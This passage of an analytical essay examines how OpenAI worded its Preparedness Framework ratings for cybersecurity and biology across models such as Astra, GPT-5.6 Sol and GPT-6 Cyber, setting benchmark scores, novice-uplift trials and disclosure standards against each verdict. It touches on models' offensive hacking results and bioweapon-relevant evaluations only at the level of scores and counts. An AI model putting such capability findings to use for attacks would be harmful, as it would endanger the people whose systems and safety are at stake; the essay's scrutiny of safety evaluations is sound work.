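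OpenAI retired the CTF challenges and CVE-Bench at the same time because they had become saturated. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had treated a model as High partly because it passed them.

### Where the evidence is thinner

Irregular's results for Astra are harder to reconcile with the verdict. On FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

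OpenAI's experts and Irregular may both be right. Irregular tested different targets, without public internet access. OpenAI gave Astra many hours and dozens of assistants, and the card doesn't say whether Irregular could do the same. Seven challenges is also a small sample, since a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 6 percent of the time.

OpenAI's models had improved greatly since February on CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the challenges, while Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once and succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average. Scores for evading detection hardly changed, at 53 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 52 percent for Astra, although the challenges may not have been identical.

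The evidence gives the least support to the word "many" in the definition. OpenAI describes successful attacks on two hardened targets but doesn't name them, since the flaws may still be unpatched. That is a good reason, but without the names nobody outside OpenAI can check how hardened the targets were. OpenAI also doesn't say how many systems would count as "many", or whether it tried others and failed.

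OpenAI also loosened the definition when it explained the rating to the public. It wrote that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The framework is stricter, requiring exploits of all severity levels in critical systems "without human intervention". The browser test fits the looser wording better, because the experts stepped in once to point Astra at the official release.

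OpenAI doesn't say which of the two conditions Astra met, though its explanation paraphrases the first. The CyScenarioBench results are more relevant to the second, but Irregular ran those challenges in simulations.

### A different kind of verdict

"Meets" is a claim that the model has reached the threshold, unlike a precautionary rating. OpenAI had not made that claim about High in either biology or cybersecurity without hedging. The September statement would be false if Astra turned out to be unable to attack many hardened systems.

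OpenAI could make such a claim because it had tested Astra on something close to the real task, unlike in biology, where it uses written tests. The Critical threshold in cybersecurity concerns what the model can do by itself. A working attack on the official release of a browser is an example of that capability, so the only remaining inference is that a model that can attack a few targets can attack many.

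The failures Irregular reported on hardened targets don't negate a confirmed success elsewhere. Because a success demonstrates a capability more readily than failures rule one out, "does not reach High" was hard to establish in 2025, and "meets" was much easier to establish in 2026.

The evidence doesn't fully explain the timing. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, once it had new security rules in place. Four days later it declared Astra Critical, its first such determination, in the same post where it said its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of releasing the model. By then, OpenAI could make that determination without having to stop any work. This doesn't mean that OpenAI waited for a convenient moment, and it had already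 paused some work in August because of the weaker finding.

On release day, OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra "meets our Critical threshold" and is the first model "to reach" that level. Further into the card, it wrote "we believe that Astra meets" the threshold. None of these phrases presents the rating as precautionary, and OpenAI expressed little doubt beyond the word "believe".

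The release also led to a second complaint under SB 53. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported on 14 September that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for "loss of control". The February complaint was about which safeguards a High rating requires, while this one was about disclosure, which a bolder rating does not address.

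### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and classified it as Critical. CNA reported that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers.

The rating needed little new argument, because GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with further training in security and so should be Critical if Astra is. OpenAI had also reasoned from one model to the next in biology, but it started there from a rating made as a precaution, whereas the cybersecurity reasoning starts from working attacks.

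The model appears to be stronger than Astra. OpenAI said the model did better on most security tasks, even excluding those Astra refused, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Although rated Critical, it scored only 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting specified flaws in remote targets, compared with 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

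Some other comparisons mostly reflect refusals. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of a test called RemoteExploitBench, but Astra refused every task, so its result does not measure how capable it is.

The new findings best support the word "many". OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. CNA reported that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. In a mock power plant run by Dragos, an industrial security company, GPT-6 Cyber found two unknown flaws in software that manages protective equipment.

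These results still come from only a few kinds of software, and hundreds of the flaws were in a single kernel rather than spread across many hardened systems. The researchers used GPT-6 Cyber alongside other models in some of this work, and the published accounts don't say how much people guided it. The Firefox results are easier for an outsider to trust. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the browser, which other advanced models had already helped to harden. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified all 81 as high severity and has begun shipping fixes.

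## The wording set against the test scores

OpenAI's biology ratings rose from Low in August 2024 to High less than a year later and have stayed there. Four tests appear in its system cards often enough to show how far the scores also rose: ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, and the tests of tacit knowledge and virology troubleshooting.

In the table, figures in brackets count refusals as successes. A dash means that OpenAI gave no comparable score.

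| Model and verdict | ProtocolQA, open-ended | Tacit knowledge | Virology troubleshooting | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 42% median; 54% upper baseline | 63% 80th percentile; 80% consensus | 40% single-answer; 22.1% multi-answer | 36.4% 80th percentile |
| GPT-4o, August 2024: Low | – | 69% | Above 40%, single-answer (tested later) | – |
| o1-preview, September 2024: Medium | – | 69.1% | – | – |
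| Deep research, February 2025: Medium, "on the cusp" | 28% | 72% | 55%, single-answer | – |
| o3, April 2025: below High, "on the cusp" | 43%, later lowered to below 42% | 63–80% | Above 40%, single-answer | – |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025: treated as High | Below 42%, but the highest so far | 63–80% | No higher than earlier models | – |
| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025: treated as High, "on the cusp" | Below ChatGPT agent | 63–80%, below o3 | Above 22.1%, multi-answer | One point above o3 |
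| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026: treated as High | Below 54% | 65% (83.8%) | Above 22.1%, multi-answer | "Slightly above prior models" |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026: treated as High | Below 54% | (Above 84.1%) | Above 31%, multi-answer | Above 48.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026: treated as High | 43.5% | (84.1% or lower) | 55.5%, multi-answer | 48.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: "reaches" High | 41.4% (45.4%) | 63.3% (90.0%) | 55.8% (63.1%), multi-answer | 48.4% (63.5%) |

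Scores in the same column are not always comparable, because OpenAI changed the tests, the scoring and the models' willingness to answer over this period. Astra's ProtocolQA score is slightly below the one OpenAI first published for o3, and its unadjusted tacit knowledge score is below GPT-4o's, which accompanied a rating of Low. Because of those changes, neither comparison is fair evidence that OpenAI's models have barely improved at laboratory biology.

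### What breaks the comparison

The virology test changed the most. For o3, OpenAI used questions with a single right answer, on which people averaged 40 percent. From GPT-5 onwards, a model had to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, and got no credit for a partly correct answer. A list of ten allows 1,023 possible answers, so guessing almost never works, and experts average only 22.1 percent. Deep research's 55 percent and Astra's 55.8 percent therefore reflect very different levels of skill. OpenAI also used 350 questions for GPT-5.6 Sol but 322 for Astra.

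Refusals distort the tacit knowledge scores. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI plotted GPT-5.4 Thinking's unadjusted score of 65 percent alongside adjusted scores for newer models, and pointed out the mismatch in the text. The chart shows a 19-point gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored 84.1 percent, but the like-for-like gain is 0.3 points.

If the questions each model refused are instead left out, GPT-5.4 Thinking gets about 80 percent right and Astra about 86 percent. That gap is roughly three questions out of 44, which could easily be due to chance. The refused questions may also have been harder or easier than the rest.

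ProtocolQA scores depend on how strictly OpenAI filters out answers found online, which is why OpenAI lowered o3's score of 43 percent. For GPT-5, OpenAI blocked a list of websites, used a classifier to flag cheating and had people review every flagged attempt. If the filtering became stricter, later scores understate the improvement since o3. OpenAI also warned in April 2025 that online discussions of ProtocolQA might have affected the results despite the filtering.

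Browsing can change a score even where no answers have leaked. It added 7 points to the released o3's score on the unpublished tacit knowledge questions, but nothing to o4-mini's. Computing time also affects scores. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 Pro to beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its specialist biology model, in some areas because Pro can use roughly ten times as much computing.

Even scores for the same model on the same test can differ. On SecureBio's ReproBAIT, OpenAI reported 85 percent for a version of Sol without refusals in the GPT-5.6 card, but only 69 percent for Sol in the Astra card. The two figures may come from different versions of the model or the test. Astra's score of 83 percent is 14 points above the later figure but 2 points below the earlier one. Because it is unclear which comparison is right, the scores are weaker evidence that Astra was better at rebuilding published biological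 AI models.

### The score change at each change of phrase

Few of OpenAI's changes of phrase coincide with two scores that can be compared.

| Change in wording | Comparable scores |
|---|---|
| "Do not enable non-experts" (o1-preview) to "on the cusp" (deep research) | Tacit knowledge: from 69.1% to 68% without browsing or 72% with it |
| "On the cusp" repeated (deep research to o3) | ProtocolQA: from 28% to 43%, later lowered to below 42% |
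| "Do not reach" High to treated as High (o3 to ChatGPT agent) | ProtocolQA: a gain of unstated size; virology: no gain |
| "No definitive evidence" dropped (GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 Thinking) | TroubleshootingBench: "slightly above prior models" |
| "Treating" as High to "reaches" High (GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra) | ProtocolQA: −2.1 or +1.9 points; virology: +0.3 or +7.6; TroubleshootingBench: +0.4 or +15.5 |

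On these tests, at least, OpenAI's wording did not follow the scores. The largest clear jump in scores came between deep research and o3, but OpenAI kept its wording the same. The most important change of wording, from below High to treated as High, came with a gain so small that OpenAI described it only as incremental.

The last row has two figures for each test because OpenAI didn't make clear whether Sol's scores include refusals. If they don't, the fair comparison is with Astra's unadjusted scores, and the two models score almost the same. If they do, Astra improved by 15.5 points on TroubleshootingBench, though OpenAI attributed such jumps mostly to refusals. Either way, the scores give little reason to change the wording from "treating" to "reaches".

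GPT-5.5 scored higher than Sol on TroubleshootingBench and higher than Terra, the best of the GPT-5.6 models, on tacit knowledge. OpenAI suggested that both tests might be saturated and that the differences could be noise. Noise is plausible for TroubleshootingBench, where 156 questions give a margin of error of about 8 points. But a test that noisy also can't detect the small gains OpenAI cited when it first rated a model High.

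SecureBio's own knowledge tests allow a better comparison, because it ran the same four on o3, gpt-5-thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| SecureBio test | Change from o3 to gpt-5-thinking | Change from gpt-5-thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | −0.6 points | +12.1 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | −4.6 points | +14.7 points |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | −1.2 points | +12.0 points |
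| World-Class Biology | +3.5 points | +20.7 points |

OpenAI's verdict changed between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, though the scores were flat on average. Over the next ten months the scores rose by 12 to 21 points, while OpenAI continued to say it was "treating" the models as High. The second column slightly overstates Sol's performance because it uses Sol's strongest configuration on each test. But the gain is too consistent to be chance, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* confirms that the version representing the released model set new highs on three of the four tests.

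OpenAI therefore had a better case for a High rating in June 2026 than in August 2025. If it had waited for a clear rise in test scores, it would probably have given its first High rating in biology between those dates. The scores don't show whether waiting would have been wise, because a knowledge test can miss a dangerous ability as well as exaggerate one.

### The same comparison in cybersecurity

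Pattern Labs, an outside security company, also tested o3 and gpt-5-thinking on hacking, so the two fields can be compared over the same period. It reported these average success rates.

| Pattern Labs challenges | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Evading detection | 51% | 51% |
| Attacking simulated networks | 29% | 49% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 29% | 35% |

OpenAI rated both models below High in cybersecurity. The sets of challenges differed slightly, but a rise of 20 points on network attacks left the cybersecurity verdict unchanged, while the biology verdict changed with no average gain on SecureBio's tests. The pattern held that autumn, when OpenAI's best score on professional capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 to 76 percent and its models still did "not reach High". (o3's 59 percent in April was on an older set. OpenAI found that models scored roughly 30 to 50 percent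 lower on the harder set it introduced in July.)

How much a gain matters depends on how far the model is from the threshold, which explains the apparent inconsistency. In August 2025, gpt-5-thinking could not complete any of OpenAI's five simulated attacks without hints, and it solved none of Pattern Labs' four hard challenges. OpenAI therefore had good reason to think the model was far from automating attacks on well-defended targets. In biology, OpenAI didn't know how far its models were from the threshold, so even a small gain could have been enough for one to reach it.

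The cybersecurity wording also came close to following a rule. OpenAI changed the verdict in February 2026, when a model first passed all three of the company's early-warning thresholds. The pass rate on complete simulated attacks had risen by 27 points, a much clearer gain than any in biology when OpenAI changed the biology verdict.

The contrast is greatest in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, where OpenAI expressed its confidence differently in each category. In cybersecurity, it treated the model as High "even though we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities". For AI self-improvement, it said it could "rule this out". In biology, it treated the model as High without saying how sure it was.

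OpenAI had evidence for ruling out High in self-improvement. One of its tests consists of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. No model scored above 8.33 percent, a clear failure on work expected of a capable research engineer. The biology tests didn't show a failure like that or show that a novice could succeed, so the same "cannot be certain" wording would have been accurate for biology.

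### Explanations for the biology wording

One explanation, which OpenAI gave in the ChatGPT agent card, is that small gains can add up to a dangerous capability. The scores support this only in part. ProtocolQA scores had risen since February 2025, and ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at searching the literature. But gpt-5-thinking showed no average gain over o3 on SecureBio's tests, so accumulated gains are a weaker reason for the August rating than for the July one.

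OpenAI said it wanted to be ready for future updates to GPT-5, which is the best-documented explanation for treating a model as High while placing it just short of the threshold. Later results fit this explanation, since SecureBio measured the large gains in later models.

It may also have been easier for OpenAI to be cautious because it had already built many of the safeguards. Early versions of them were running on o3 by June 2025, which is consistent with this, but OpenAI did not say that the safeguards affected the rating.

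Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is also part of the explanation, because it made a High rating compatible with release. Its text does not show that the new rule prompted the High ratings. OpenAI released o3 under version 2 and rated it below High, so the rule change alone was not enough, and OpenAI still had to choose to rate a model High as a precaution.

OpenAI's treatment of gpt-oss fits the same account. This was the only time that summer that OpenAI said a new model did not reach High in biology, and a High rating would have been hard to reconcile with publishing the weights. However, OpenAI also tested gpt-oss more aggressively than its other models.

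Anthropic's example may also have influenced OpenAI. Two months before ChatGPT agent's release, Anthropic, a large competitor, had shown with Claude Opus 4 that a company could take such a precaution and still sell the product. But OpenAI does not appear to have cited Anthropic's decision as a reason, and since both companies were looking at similar scores, they could have reached the same conclusion independently.

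Legal exposure explains the least. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it can't easily explain the first High rating, which came six months earlier, or why OpenAI stopped repeating that it had no "definitive evidence", a phrase it first left out in September 2025. If lawyers had wanted expressions of doubt removed in 2026, they would presumably have removed the one about cybersecurity from the GPT-5.4 card too. The law may still have made OpenAI more careful about its commitments on safeguards, but no published evidence shows that it changed the biology verdicts.

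OpenAI may have left out the hedge simply because it was carrying over an earlier rating and did not think to restate the doubts behind it. In the GPT-5.4 card, it wrote that it was "continuing to treat" the model as High, as it had done for GPT-5.2. The doubt returned in the GPT-5.6 card, where OpenAI used the cautious wording about precaution and laboratory studies that it later repeated for Astra, so the omission does not look like part of a deliberate, steady move towards greater certainty.

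OpenAI most likely became more cautious about evidence it already had, after a rule change and existing safeguards had made caution less burdensome. OpenAI's statements document the caution. The lighter burden follows from the framework, but its influence on the decision is an inference.

### What trials with novices found

Test scores measure only indirectly how much a model helps a beginner. The most direct evidence comes from a randomized laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. They gave 153 participants either internet access alone or internet access and AI models from mid-2025, the generation that includes o3. Of those with the models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

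Earlier trials used written work, and some of them found much larger effects.

| Model | Task | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Written questions, share passed by novices (Righetti's estimates) | 20–30% | 50–70% |
| Claude Opus 4, without safeguards, 2025 | Written plan, average score | 25% | 63% |
| ChatGPT agent, with safeguards, 2025 | Two written quizzes, average scores | 44.7% and 37.8% | 50.5% and 36.9% |
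| Mid-2025 models (Hong and colleagues) | Laboratory work, share who finished | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trials differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. But both large effects come from written tasks, where a participant can hand in much of what the model produces, while a participant in a laboratory still has to carry out the work. This pattern supports the objection that written tests overstate what a novice could do. It also gives some support to OpenAI's 2024 claim that making a weapon takes hands-on skills a chatbot cannot replace.

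The laboratory result doesn't rule out that the models helped. The percentages fit 4 people out of 77 with the models and 5 out of 76 without them, so two more successes in the first group would have reversed the result. By a standard approximation, the true completion rate with the models could be between about 0.2 and 2.8 times the rate without them. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

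Hong and colleagues later used a statistical model to estimate the effect of AI assistance on individual tasks. Their best estimate was that it made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI assistance may therefore have lowered the success rate somewhat, raised it modestly, or more than doubled it.

Small effects on single tasks could matter more over a whole project. If a novice had to complete three independent tasks, and the models multiplied the chance of success on each by 1.4, the chance of completing all three would be 2.7 times as high. Using the ends of the range instead of 1.4 gives 0.4 to 18 times. The example is simplified, because the tasks may not be independent and a chance of success can't exceed 100 percent. But it shows why a trial can leave a lot of uncertainty about a long project even when the estimated effect on each task looks modest.

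For models of mid-2025, these results support OpenAI's July 2025 statement about ChatGPT agent that there is "no definitive evidence" of High capability. The range for single tasks includes no effect, and the completion rate was slightly lower with the models than without them.

Whether "cannot rule out" is also justified depends on how much uplift counts as High, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If the threshold were a doubling of a novice's success on a task, the trial could not rule it out, because its range extends to 2.62 times. If the threshold were 2.8 times, the limit Anthropic used for its written planning trial, the trial would narrowly rule it out at the usual 95 percent level. However, Anthropic chose that limit for a different kind of task, so it doesn't automatically apply here.

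The framework defines uplift against a fixed 2021 baseline, but people using the internet in 2025 could find material published since then. If that material helped them, the trial understates uplift by that definition.

The results are much weaker evidence about Astra. Models' scores on SecureBio's tests have improved considerably since mid-2025, and some of that improvement may carry over into practical help. No randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. For Astra, "cannot rule out" would be a fair statement about novices, but OpenAI has not published a result that would support "reaches."

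### What a card must disclose

STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations published in 2025, lists the information an outsider needs to judge such a verdict. It asks developers to explain how each test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, which version of the model they tested and how hard they tried to draw out its abilities. It also asks them to report scores with their uncertainty, compare them with human performance, and explain how the results led to the conclusion.

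For each of the four tests, the Astra card gives the number of questions, the ability the test was meant to measure, an indicative threshold, and scores with and without refusals. The earlier o3 card gave no thresholds for biology and showed most of the scores only in charts.

The human baselines are less informative than they look. OpenAI set the TroubleshootingBench threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 experts, which is close to the third-best person's score, so a different 12 experts could have produced a noticeably different threshold. It did not say how many people's scores the 80 percent baseline for tacit knowledge is based on. Besides relabelling ProtocolQA's 54 percent, it called 22.1 percent on the virology test the median expert score in the GPT-5.4 card and the mean in the GPT-5.6 card. These changes may be slips, but someone checking a verdict needs to know which description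 is right.

The lack of helpful-only scores for Astra on the High tests is more serious. Without them, readers know only that its tacit knowledge score lies within a range of almost 27 points that includes the threshold. The text on the four High tests also omits whether Astra could browse, although browsing had affected o3's scores.

OpenAI has still not explained how it uses test scores to decide a rating. It did not say, for instance, whether two passes would have been enough for Astra's High rating or whether some tests count more than others. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed thresholds in advance. If it published them, along with the uplift they are meant to represent, outsiders could check whether new wording reflects a new result.

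OpenAI could make that check easier by retesting one older model for each card, with the same questions, tools and treatment of refusals. If it had included o3 in every biology table since April 2025, readers could have seen directly how much had changed since OpenAI last said a flagship model was below High.
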